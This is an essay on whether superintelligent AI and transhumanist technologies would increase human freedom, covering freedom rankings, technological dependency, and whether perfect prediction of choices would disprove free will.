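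Max More, a philosopher who helped found modern transhumanism, is also concerned with limits inside the mind. His *Principles of Extropy* (2003) calls for removing "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" to continuing development. "Extropy" is his word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. He thinks evolution left people with urges that push them into hostility and fear, and that technology could help people overcome these urges. Frankfurt's unwilling addict shows why this might matter. A treatment that removed the craving would let the addict act on the desire the addict wants to act on, which would increase free will as well as comfort. This is probably the advocates' best example because it doesn't depend on giving anyone new gadgets or more things to do.

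Neither writer thinks the aim should be happiness. Apotheon argues that a world built to maximise pleasure might eliminate people who refuse to be happy, and warns against becoming "a housepet for machine overlords". More opposes central control by experts because he thinks no group of experts can understand a whole society of people like themselves. He wants each person to decide in what ways to change or stay the same. Apotheon is less consistent about individual choice. In the essay's free society, crime survives only among the mentally ill, "who could be corrected", but Apotheon doesn't discuss whether they would want to be.

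### What superintelligence could remove

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the most detailed account of how AI might lift these limits. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecasts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because experiments and construction take time.

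The forecast rests on the claim that a very small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. These are mainly tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one such major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks AI could raise the rate at least tenfold by supplying talent, since the same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly and many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that AI could raise the rate a hundredfold, because cells take days to grow and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

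This argument about tools is reasonable, though one can always find discoveries that look overdue in hindsight. Thorstad's figures on the falling yield of drug research suggest that better tools have not so far been enough to keep treatments coming at the old rate. Amodei would answer that AI could do nearly everything biologists do, including designing the experiments, whereas earlier tools only helped them.

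He expects most diseases to yield, along with most mental illness, and includes addiction and depression among the conditions that give hundreds of millions of people a very low quality of life. He describes the result partly in terms of freedom, predicting more "biological freedom" and more control over one's own mind. Uploading, in which a computer runs a functional copy of someone's brain, falls outside his ten-year window. (Whether an upload would be the same person is a separate dispute.)

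Kurzweil is bolder about ageing. According to *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), one chapter of *The Singularity is Nearer* opens with the headline that diligent people will achieve "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030. This is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Sarosiek objects that ageing involves not only molecular damage, which tiny robots might repair, but also interactions between genes, the environment and the body's regulatory systems. Amodei notes that anti-ageing drugs need decades of observation, so researchers might double the human lifespan within the period his forecast covers without yet knowing it, and nobody in 2030 will be able to confirm that a healthy sixty-year-old will live to 150.

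Even if people stopped ageing, they would still die from accidents and other causes. If the chance of dying were one in a thousand each year, half of them would be dead after about 690 years. Living that long would still be a very large gain in self-determination. Someone could work in payroll for thirty years, train as a nurse, spend a century nursing and then learn the cello.

Ruth has never trained as a nurse because she needs the wage from her payroll job, and a cure for ageing would not change that. If machines produced enough for everyone and she had a share of it, she could leave payroll and turn down any other job she disliked. Amodei expects people to stay employable for a while after AI becomes better than them at most tasks, because if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent becomes more valuable and people can specialise in it. He thinks AI will eventually be so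 good and so cheap that specialising will no longer keep people employable. People would then be free from compulsory work only if someone had arranged for them to have an income without it.

### A right to change and a right to refuse

Removing biological limits would not make people freer if someone else decided how to use the new techniques. Transhumanists therefore want people to have a right to change their own bodies. In *Morphological Freedom*, based on a 2001 talk, Sandberg (2013) derives this right from rights that most people already accept. He argues that a right to life means little without a right to seek happiness, and because people have different ideas of happiness, they need freedom to act on their own. They cannot be free if others control their bodies, so they have a right to their bodies. If someone's happiness depends on a bodily change, from dyed hair to a change of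 sex, the right to freedom must include a right to make that change. Sandberg extends this to the brain, because freedom of thought requires freedom of brain activity.

Morphological freedom is a negative right. If Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to help him get it. The right also protects people who want no change, which he considers the most compelling reason for it. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing every disabled person. Many would be delighted, but others have built their lives and identities around their bodies as they are. A ban on forced treatment would not fully protect them, because the official could still denounce them as irresponsible and a waste of public money. Sandberg thinks they need a recognised right to have a different body. He also argues that governments should leave such decisions to individuals, because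 an individual's mistake mostly affects that person, while a central authority's mistake affects everyone.

A critic in The New Atlantis sees the idea as an attempt to push liberalism to its logical extreme, and Sandberg might accept that description. A more serious difficulty is that Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special case. Those changes may matter most after a singularity. If Ruth takes a treatment that makes her love payroll work, her desires will differ from those she had when she consented, and it isn't obvious whether the right protects the happiness of the earlier Ruth or the later one.

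Sandberg also worries little about social pressure. He expects that in a society that values diversity, some people will always refuse what the majority chooses, and others will respect them for it. That seems right for tattoos, but less so for the arithmetic implant that Ruth might need to keep her job.

### Do more options mean more freedom?

Much of the advocates' case assumes that people with more options are freer. Economists have tried to state precisely when this is true. They treat the options open to a person as a set, called an opportunity set, and look for a rule that ranks such sets by how much freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions, or axioms, that any such ranking should meet:

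- *No choice, no difference.* Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- *Two are better than one.* A set with two different options offers more freedom than a set with only one of them.
- *Independence.* If a new option joins two sets that both lacked it, their ranking relative to each other stays the same.

In symbols, with ≽ for "offers at least as much freedom as", ~ for "offers the same freedom as" and ≻ for "offers more freedom than", the axioms are as follows:

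{x} ~ {y}

{x, y} ≻ {x}, if x and y differ

A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, if z is in neither A nor B

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies these three harmless-looking conditions if the number of possible options is finite and the ranking is consistent (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). Under that ranking, A ≽ B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B.

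For example, suppose Ruth could have either of two sets of jobs. One contains nursing and baking, and the other contains payroll jobs at the east and west hospitals, which differ only in the bus she would catch. Nursing alone offers as much freedom as east payroll alone, because neither gives her a choice. Adding baking to both keeps them equal, so nursing and baking tie with east payroll and baking. Baking alone also ties with west payroll alone, and adding east payroll to both means that east payroll and baking tie with the two payroll jobs. So nursing and baking offer exactly as much freedom as the two payroll jobs. If a third hospital offers the same payroll job, the payroll set offers more freedom than nursing and baking.

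Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", and most later work has looked for an alternative. Independence is the suspect axiom. If Ruth has only nursing in one case and only east payroll in the other, adding west payroll to both gives her a real choice in the first case and almost none in the second. Under independence, the two cases still offer equal freedom, because the axiom doesn't account for how the new option compares with the existing one.

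One repair is to count kinds of option. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, describes a later rule of Pattanaik and Xu's that sorts options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and ranks sets by the number of groups. Another approach is to look at quality. The simplest rule of this sort ranks each set by its best option for the person choosing. If nursing is Ruth's first choice, baking her second and payroll her last, the rules give different answers:

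| Ruth's options | Number of options | Kinds of option | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three near-identical payroll jobs | 3 | 1 | Payroll |
| Nursing or baking | 2 | 2 | Nursing |
| Nursing only | 1 | 1 | Nursing |

Counting options ranks the payroll jobs highest, while the best-option rule ranks them lowest. Oddly, though, under the best-option rule, choosing nursing over baking is no freer than having nursing as the only job. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, makes the same point about Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. Under that rule, she loses nothing if society removes every other career. Foster considers a third approach, which starts from Jill's uncertainty about what she will want. One set of options then offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might turn out to have. Unchosen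 options matter again because she might need them.

This version supports the advocates' case better than counting options does. An eighty-year-old can often guess what she will want for the rest of her life, but nobody could guess what they will want in the year 2500. People who live longer and can change themselves more might develop more preferences, so they have more reason to keep varied options open. Foster shows that when someone is equally likely to develop any possible preferences, a related method can reduce to counting options.

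Preferences also make freedom hard to measure when they adapt to circumstances. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools and he comes to prefer farming. Under a ranking based on his current preferences, he is absurdly still as free as before. Costella argues that rankings can avoid this by valuing options for what a person can express by choosing or rejecting them. By that standard, most people who have lost the ability to walk would gain more freedom from a treatment that restored it than from a million new films.

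All these rules leave out the effort of choosing. Foster's approach assumes that extra options have some value and that the work of deciding doesn't outweigh it. More writes that self-direction becomes more important as options multiply. Someone with no clear purpose, faced with an enormous range of options, could hand the decision to an assistant, as Ruth did.

### A new set of dependencies

The journalist Mark O'Connell spent time with transhumanists and was disturbed by their faith in machines. He wrote that their total emancipation from biology could equally be a "final and total enslavement to technology". The philosopher John Danaher examined this alleged paradox in a 2017 lecture, which he published on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions.

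Danaher starts from a 1960 proposal by Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who compared an astronaut in a capsule to a fish that takes a little water with it onto land. They suggested altering the body to suit space instead, and coined the word "cyborg" for the result. The altered astronaut no longer needs the capsule but needs the implants. Danaher sees the same pattern in the transhumanists' wish for *biological freedom*, the ability to make choices without the limits of one's biological constitution. Technology can provide this freedom but also introduce new limits. Companies may attach conditions to its use, as when an insurer offers lower premiums to customers who wear a health monitor. Companies may also gain the power to interfere with users, even if they never exercise it. And people may become helpless without the technology, like drivers who follow satellite navigation even when they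 can see it is wrong.

The danger depends on the type of technology. An abacus strengthens its user's skills, and the user can put it down. Danaher worries more about devices that work inside the body and replace human abilities instead of extending them, because people cannot easily separate themselves from such devices.

Danaher replies to O'Connell that transhumanism contains no real paradox. Transhumanists do not have to want machines that replace them, and most would prefer implants that extend what people can already do. No one can be perfectly free, since anything that acts in the world is also subject to it. Danaher borrows three conditions of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz: the ability to reason towards one's goals, worthwhile options, and independence from others. More of one can mean less of another. A hermit is independent but has few options, and someone who automates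 their retirement savings gives up some control now to have more later. Danaher therefore sees transhumanism as a proposal to accept some technological limits in exchange for escaping biological ones. Transhumanists and their critics disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but the terms of the trade still matter. Suppose a treatment keeps Ruth's body at the age of forty, as long as a company sends monthly updates. She would be foolish to refuse it merely because it makes her dependent, since the alternative is to grow old and die. But the treatment would let the company make demands of her, which natural aging does not let anyone do. If several firms made the updates, or if the law guaranteed them, she would gain the same years with much less domination. Whether a singularity would be a good trade therefore depends partly on conditions such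 as competition and legal protection, which machines would not guarantee however intelligent they were.

### Would anything be worth choosing?

If machines can do everything better and people can undo any mistake, choices may lose their point. Danaher himself raises part of this worry, arguing that choices have value because people have to make them at particular times. If he could always rewind the clock, he writes, "nothing would really matter because everything would be revisable". Sarosiek similarly suggests that a life gets its value from the awareness that it will end.

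A longer life would still not let people undo the past. If Ruth could live for a thousand years, she could correct a bad choice of career, but she could not go back and attend her sister's wedding. Other people would still remember what she had done, and some would have stopped waiting for her. If Sarosiek's argument applied to every increase in lifespan, it would also count against ordinary medicine, yet few people think life became less meaningful when life expectancy rose from forty to eighty.

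The problem of redundancy is more difficult. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores it in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved all practical problems. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which leisure activities lose their practical purpose too. Many people who stopped working would exercise, study or bring up children. But if a pill could keep them fit, a device could give them knowledge directly and a robot were better with children, they would have little practical reason to do any of this themselves.

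Yudkowsky had joked about the same problem in his essays on "fun theory", a 2008–2009 series on what would make a very good future worth living in. In the joke, people who no longer have to work play computer games, but the games take effort, so they write programs to play for them. He thinks it is a mistake to treat all effort as something to eliminate, and that a good future would remove dull and painful work but leave people difficult things to do. Yudkowsky also argues that an extra option can spoil the others. A game with an easy route always in view might be less fun even for players who never took it, because they would have to keep refusing it.

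Amodei replies that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys getting faster at cycling up a mountain, and it doesn't matter to him that someone else is much faster. Bostrom adds that people can create purposes by adopting goals that rule out shortcuts. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in does not achieve the golfer's aim. People could similarly agree to block Yudkowsky's easy route for themselves. They would have fewer options by their own choice, which is hard to describe as a loss of freedom.

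These replies work well for cycling and golf but less well for Ruth, who wanted to be a nurse because patients needed looking after. If machines look after them better, she can still put on a uniform and take temperatures, but her original reason for doing so will be gone. Bostrom's best answer is that some purposes depend on what other people want. A patient may want a human being to sit with them, and a better machine cannot satisfy that wish. Ruth's plan still makes sense if enough patients feel that way. If they prefer the machines, she will be free to do almost anything else, but she won't be needed in the way she hoped. That would be a real loss to her, though the patients would presumably still want the better care.

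### Who would gain the freedom?

Advocates usually describe what "people" or "humanity" could do, but particular companies and governments would own the machines. Apotheon asks why anyone would steal if they lived on the internet and needed no food or shelter. An uploaded person would still need electricity and computing power, and whoever owned the servers could switch them off.

Sarosiek expects the benefits to go mainly to a privileged few, and criticizes Kurzweil for treating control and distribution as technical problems that progress will solve. In *Freedom as an Issue in the Context of Transhumanism and Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmet Dağ (2023) worries that biological freedom could reduce social freedom, arguing that differences in enhancement would create superior and inferior classes, and perhaps relations of master and slave. Sandberg answers that the cost of a new technique tends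 to fall exponentially relative to wages, and that techniques now spread in much less time than a human generation. Amodei gives the example of mobile phones, which began as a luxury. Most people now have phones of similar quality.

Falling prices are a good answer to unequal access to phones, but a singularity would make delays more harmful. If AI fits a century of medical progress into ten years, a country that gets each treatment five years late will be behind by what used to be fifty years of progress. Some of its people will die of conditions that doctors elsewhere can already cure, and a later fall in price won't help them. Amodei points out that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest, but he is less confident that AI can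 fix this inequality than that it can invent the cures.

A service can also be cheap to use but controlled by someone else. Ruth's AI assistant cost her almost nothing, and its maker could still shut her out of the job market. Control would matter in the same way for the income she would need in a world without jobs. Amodei mentions a large universal basic income as one possibility, and as another an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding. Either might pay her the same amount. But she could spend her days as she liked if she had a basic income that the law guaranteed and voters could defend, while in the other economy she would have to keep doing things the AI systems chose to reward.

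## If a machine could predict every choice, would free will be disproved?

Suppose a superintelligence studies Ruth for a year and then lists everything she will choose in the next one, from her sandwiches to whether she finally applies for a nursing course. When the year is over she reads the list, and every line is right. Many people feel that such a list would prove she had never been free. Their argument has three premises:

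1. A superintelligence could predict every choice a person makes.
2. If a machine can predict a choice with certainty, the person could not have chosen otherwise.
3. A person who could not have chosen otherwise did not choose freely.

The argument that perfect prediction would mean nobody chooses freely doesn't work as it stands, mainly because it confuses knowing what people will do with making them do it. But a machine that was always right would still be evidence about how people choose, and some theories of free will would be hard to reconcile with it.

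### Does prediction remove alternatives?

The second premise owes some of its appeal to a slip in logic. If the machine correctly predicts that Ruth will apply, then of course she will apply, since otherwise the prediction would be incorrect. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily":

□(the machine correctly predicts that Ruth applies → Ruth applies)

This doesn't show that Ruth had to apply, which would be written □(Ruth applies). It is equally necessary that if an accurate film shows her filling in the form, she filled it in, but nobody thinks the film made her do it.

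Unlike a film, a prediction comes before the choice. By the time Ruth decides, the machine has already written its list, and she can't change it. But what it wrote depends on what she is like, and if she had been going to decide against nursing, it would have written something else. A falling barometer also comes before the storm without causing it. If Ruth had no alternative, something else must have fixed both her choice and the list, and determinism is the obvious candidate.

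Prediction doesn't require determinism. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) recalls lunches at a restaurant in Santa Fe where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order because he was consistent, whether or not determinism is true. Conversely, a determined event can be impossible to predict in practice. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome, and nobody can measure the starting conditions perfectly.

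Strict determinism is probably false. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, considers physical indeterminism about as settled as evolution. Experiments on separated pairs of particles give results that nothing could have fixed beforehand, unless the particles communicate faster than light or their states were correlated in advance with the experimenters' choice of measurements. But indeterminism does little to support free will. As Lloyd notes, people toss a coin when they can't make a decision themselves, so a choice that came down to a random event in the brain would hardly be more theirs than a determined one. The prediction argument therefore doesn't require certainty. If the machine gave exact odds for everything Ruth might do, as physicists can for a radioactive atom, most people disturbed by the list would also be disturbed by the odds.

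Compatibilists deny that either threatens freedom. Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that people confuse being caused with being controlled. A controller has to monitor what it controls and correct it, as someone does when flying a model aeroplane. The distant past can't do that, and neither can a machine that only observes. Dennett also discussed Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other when he refused to recant. Luther wasn't trying to escape responsibility. His friends could probably have predicted his stand, because it came from his convictions. If the machine's prediction that Ruth will apply is based on her concern for patients and the thought she has given the decision, it should worry her no more than his friends' prediction should have worried Luther.

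Luther's case also counts against the third premise, which Frankfurt attacked in a 1969 paper. He imagined someone who secretly arranges to force a person to act in a certain way if the person shows signs of deciding against it. The person decides to act that way for ordinary reasons, so the schemer never intervenes. The person had no alternative but still seems responsible. Compatibilists conclude that freedom requires only *guidance control*, which means steering one's own actions, while incompatibilists usually demand *regulative control*, which also requires alternatives that are really open.

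Aaronson summarises an incompatibilist argument, Peter van Inwagen's *Consequence Argument*. If determinism is true, the state of the universe 100 million years ago fixed today's choices. Nobody can alter that state, so nobody can alter today's choices, and nobody has free will. The argument doesn't depend on prediction, so it would be just as strong if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

For an incompatibilist, the list is evidence about whether Ruth's choices were open. Suppose she made twenty choices during the year that were truly open, with an even chance of going either way. The machine could get all twenty right only by luck, and the odds against that are about a million to one. A perfect list would therefore suggest that she made few such choices, and perfect lists for everyone would come close to refuting libertarians who think people make them often. An excellent list with a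 few errors would be weaker evidence. The philosopher Robert Kane has suggested that people exercise free will mainly in a small number of "self-forming" actions that help to define who they are, and a machine could predict nearly all everyday choices correctly but still get those wrong.

Calì, in *Free will and algorithms*, argues that AI's predictive power seems to conflict with every theory of freedom, including compatibilism. This overlooks the compatibilists' reply. Calì adds that if people, rather than earlier events, start their actions, then their free actions could never be predicted. But this can't defend free will if a machine does predict every choice, because its success would be evidence that people lack that kind of freedom.

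### Doing the opposite

The list was right partly because Ruth didn't see it until the year was over. Suppose instead that the machine has to tell her in advance whether she will apply, and she is determined to do the opposite. Let P be the prediction and A her action, with 1 for applying and 0 for not applying. A correct prediction needs P = A, but her policy is A = 1 − P. Together these give P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. More intelligence wouldn't help, because any prediction the machine announced would be wrong even if it had a perfect model of her policy.

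Ruth doesn't need free will to defy the machine's prediction. Ismael points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that a device designed to defy any revealed prediction is physically possible. For example, an engineer could wire a lamp to switch on whenever the machine announced "off". Ruth's defiance therefore proves neither that she has free will nor that determinism is false. She does have what *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) calls "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions that she learns about. An oracle in a Greek tragedy can tell the hero his fate and still be right, but a machine's prediction would be unreliable once it was revealed to someone able and determined to defy it.

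Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued for a stronger result, in which the person works out the prediction without being told. This person wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows all the predictor's data, and has time to repeat the calculation before choosing. If the data implied that he would take the red card, he would discover this and take another, so the data can't imply any correct prediction. Scriven thought this much more serious than having to keep a prediction secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He compared the result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain systems of mathematics always contain a statement they can't prove, however much anyone strengthens them. Similarly, more knowledge about the person would make some new predictions possible and others impossible.

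Even on Scriven's account, defiance has limits. Someone with three options can always prove two predictors wrong at once, but not three, because three predictors could cover all the options between them. Scriven also believed that a contrary person could defeat statistical predictions by doing something (100 − r) per cent of the time whenever the prediction was r per cent. But a prediction of 50 per cent would still be correct. To defeat every percentage, the person would need a policy with a sudden jump, such as always doing it if the announced chance is 50 per cent or less and never doing it if the chance is higher.

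In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that the main proof, by Scriven, assumes without saying so that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate enough to allow for whatever the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to calculate enough to duplicate the predictor's work. Each needs more as the other does more, so it may be impossible for both to finish. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is right, but if it doesn't finish, it can only guess. For every predictor there could be an avoider who escapes it, and for every avoider a predictor who succeeds. Scriven needed a single avoider whom no possible predictor could predict, and he had no good reason to think there could be one.

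Rummens and Cuypers object that speed of calculation is irrelevant if the predictor has to write down its answer by a fixed time and the agent then reads it. That is correct, but it depends on the agent seeing the answer. They also accept that an observer outside a deterministic universe could foresee everything in it, including the predictor's mistake. Lewis and Richardson's point matters most in a contest between Ruth and a superintelligence, because she couldn't duplicate its calculations and so could defy only the predictions it told her.

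The machine could also prove afterwards that it had predicted her choice. Aaronson suggests it could seal its prediction in an envelope, or publish it in encrypted form and release the key once she had acted. He thinks that if it did this reliably, her view of herself would probably change as radically as if she had known the predictions in advance. The paradox therefore limits what the machine can tell her beforehand, but not what it can predict.

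### Lloyd's test for free will

Lloyd used the theory of computation to explain why people feel free even if their choices are determined. He treats a *decider* as anything that takes in a question and produces a yes or a no by steps that a computer could simulate. Imagine numbering all the possible deciders and questions and putting their answers in an endless table, which begins like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
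|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | no | **yes** |

Each decider has a deadline, and failing to answer in time counts as a no. Suppose one program could work out any answer in the table within the same deadline. A programmer could use it to build a contrary decider that reverses the answers on the diagonal, giving no, yes, no and so on. This decider also meets the deadline, so it must have its own row in the table, say row 50. But then its answer to question 50 must be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. So no such program exists, and any general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. The result is stronger without a deadline, because Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can always tell whether a decider will ever reach an answer.

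Deciders that can simulate themselves face the same limit. Simulating your own decision takes longer than making it, so you generally can't know what you will decide until you have decided. Lloyd thinks the feeling of freedom comes from this limit, and proposes a four-question test for free will, though it actually tests whether one believes one has it. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I model my own behaviour and other people's, at least partly? Can I predict my own decisions? Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe in their own free will, and anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. A smartphone's operating system has the abilities needed to pass, and Lloyd doesn't think it has to be conscious to do so.

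Lloyd claims more than the theorem supports when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The theorem applies to methods that work for every possible decider, and shows only that such methods must sometimes be slower than the decider. Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch with less effort than he spent choosing it. The theorem also measures effort in steps of calculation, not seconds, so a computer that ran the same steps a thousand times faster would finish before the decider. Lloyd imagines a fast simulation of your brain showing you the decision you are still struggling to reach, and says this would be demoralising. Aaronson adds that the theorem doesn't rule out one person predicting another if the first has slightly more computing power. Being predictable to someone else also seems a greater threat to freedom than being predictable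 to oneself.

### Aaronson's freebits

Aaronson looks for an obstacle to prediction that no amount of computing power could overcome. He sets aside free will, which he finds too hard to define, and discusses what he calls *Knightian freedom*. A system has it if no outside observer could predict its behaviour, or even give accurate odds, without destroying the system. He thinks free will requires Knightian freedom and perhaps other things. He is sceptical of his own proposal, and claims only that it is coherent and that scientists could test it.

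Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that people can't measure with probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from the kind they can. Almost everyone would give the same odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones will be even in three weeks, but there is no agreed way to calculate the odds that humans will contact aliens in the next 500 years. If some choices were uncertain in the way that alien contact is, they would be neither determined nor random like the roll of a die.

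Aaronson's next step is to ask what could stop a machine from learning enough about Ruth's brain to calculate the odds. In quantum mechanics, a *qubit*, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, which combines 0 and 1 in proportions set by the numbers α and β. Measuring the qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information. The machine can't avoid this by making copies first. A copier that worked on ordinary bits would turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they act on each part of a combination separately, so the copier would turn the qubit into

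α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two true copies would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These can match only if α or β is zero, when the qubit was effectively an ordinary bit. This result is called the *no-cloning theorem*.

The theorem isn't enough by itself, because the machine might have information about where a qubit came from. If a laser in the next room produced it, the machine could examine the laser and calculate the odds. Aaronson therefore needs qubits whose history goes back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything that a machine could have measured harmlessly. He calls them *freebits*, and nobody knows whether they exist. One candidate is the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. But this radiation was released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and the hot matter of that time may have erased any trace of earlier qubits.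 A deep mine would also block the radiation, and it seems implausible that people lose their freedom when they enter one.

Freebits would also have to influence decisions. A single photon might disturb a few molecules beside one of the channels that make a neuron fire, and the brain might amplify the change until Ruth applied for the course instead of staying in payroll. This would have to happen within a reasonable time, such as ten seconds rather than a year. The photon also couldn't leave other large traces that the machine could measure instead. Aaronson thinks neuroscientists may know much more about both conditions within fifty years.

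Finally, he needs a reply to the Consequence Argument, since nobody today chose the state of the early universe. He accepts that people can't change large-scale facts about the past, such as whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone. But he suggests that today's choices might help determine microscopic facts that left no record. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so they don't rule this out. He avoids contradictions by limiting this backward influence to facts that have no other effects.

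The proposal matters for anyone who hopes to copy a mind. A perfect predictor of Ruth would respond to every situation exactly as she would, and Aaronson sees no way to distinguish it from a second Ruth. If such copies were possible, she could make a backup before a dangerous climb. She could also travel to Mars as data, but the original Ruth would still be on Earth, and someone would have to decide what to do with her. If her brain depends on freebits, nobody could copy her perfectly. Physicists can transfer a quantum state to another place, but the process destroys the original, so it would not produce a second Ruth. Aaronson would treat deleting the last copy of a simulated person as murder, but deleting one of several identical copies as more like damage to property. A person with freebits could never have identical copies, so the second case would not apply to them.

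His point about predictors also weakens the original argument against free will. If a machine can predict Ruth's decision only by running a copy of her that weighs the same reasons, then those reasons produce the answer both times, and it would be strange to conclude that her reasoning makes no difference.

One objection is that the weather is chaotic too, and nobody thinks it is free. Aaronson replies that one extra butterfly may change whether a storm happens but hardly changes its probability, whereas a neuron close to firing might change the odds of a decision that affects the rest of someone's life. In the objection he takes most seriously, a deterministic AI that can talk like a person breaks ties between its options using the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil's movements depend on freebits, the AI seems to gain a capacity for freedom when someone connects the gerbil and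 lose it when they disconnect it. Aaronson answers that the brain's source of unpredictability, unlike the gerbil, may be inseparable from its thinking. This answer would fail if tiny robots could one day record everything relevant to Ruth's thinking without disturbing any freebits.

Even if Aaronson's proposal succeeds, a photon from the early universe doesn't obviously give Ruth more say over her career than a coin toss would. Aaronson says that freebits would be only one ingredient in her decisions and that her brain would still do the thinking, but he doesn't explain how they would add to her control. If freebits exist, a superintelligence couldn't predict everything, but that wouldn't show that people have free will. And if freebits rarely changed a decision, a machine could still predict correctly nearly all the time without accounting for them.

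### How predictable are people now?

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. They asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot moving round a clock face when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of activity, the *readiness potential*, which began on average about 550 milliseconds before the movement, whereas the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding. But Aaronson explains that Libet's method was a poor test of prediction, because it didn't show how often the same build-up occurred with no movement afterwards.

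In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down, and a movement begins when it happens to cross a threshold. The change in activity x over a short time Δt is

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a weak, steady push to move that comes from the instructions, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and cξ is random noise. The push alone leaves activity just below the threshold, and noise carries it over. Researchers average their recordings backwards from the moment of movement, so they select the occasions when the noise was rising. If someone averaged the charts of randomly moving share prices up to the moment each first reached £10, they would also see a smooth climb that nobody had planned. Schurger's team supported the model by interrupting people with a click that told them to move at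 once. The fastest responses came when the signal had already drifted in the right direction. If the model is right, the early part of the readiness potential isn't a decision, and people commit to moving at about the time they say they feel the urge. That would remove Libet's apparent evidence against conscious choice, but it wouldn't settle whether determinism is true.

Later researchers tried to predict which choice people would make. Soon and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they chose between a left and a right button, and predicted the choice four or more seconds ahead with about 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that asked users to keep pressing G or H, and it predicted the next key about 70 per cent of the time from the previous ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Soon's team left long gaps between choices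 to prevent such patterns. Still, it shows why beating chance is a low standard, and Aaronson wants to know whether a scanner can predict choices better than a person could without one.

Language models have brought prediction closer to the choices people care about. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The simulations matched people's actual answers to a long-running social survey about 69 per cent of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time, so the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Simulations given only basic demographic facts scored 71 per cent on the same relative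 scale, so the interviews helped a good deal, but much of the accuracy was possible without them. The simulations did worse on economic games, in which people decided how to divide or risk money.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, predicts behaviour in psychology experiments. They trained an existing language model on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, then tested it on participants whose choices were not in the training data. Its average error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual choice, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means that Centaur typically gave the option people chose a 64 per cent chance, while the specialised models gave it 57 per cent. Centaur's predictions are clearly better, but still far from certain.

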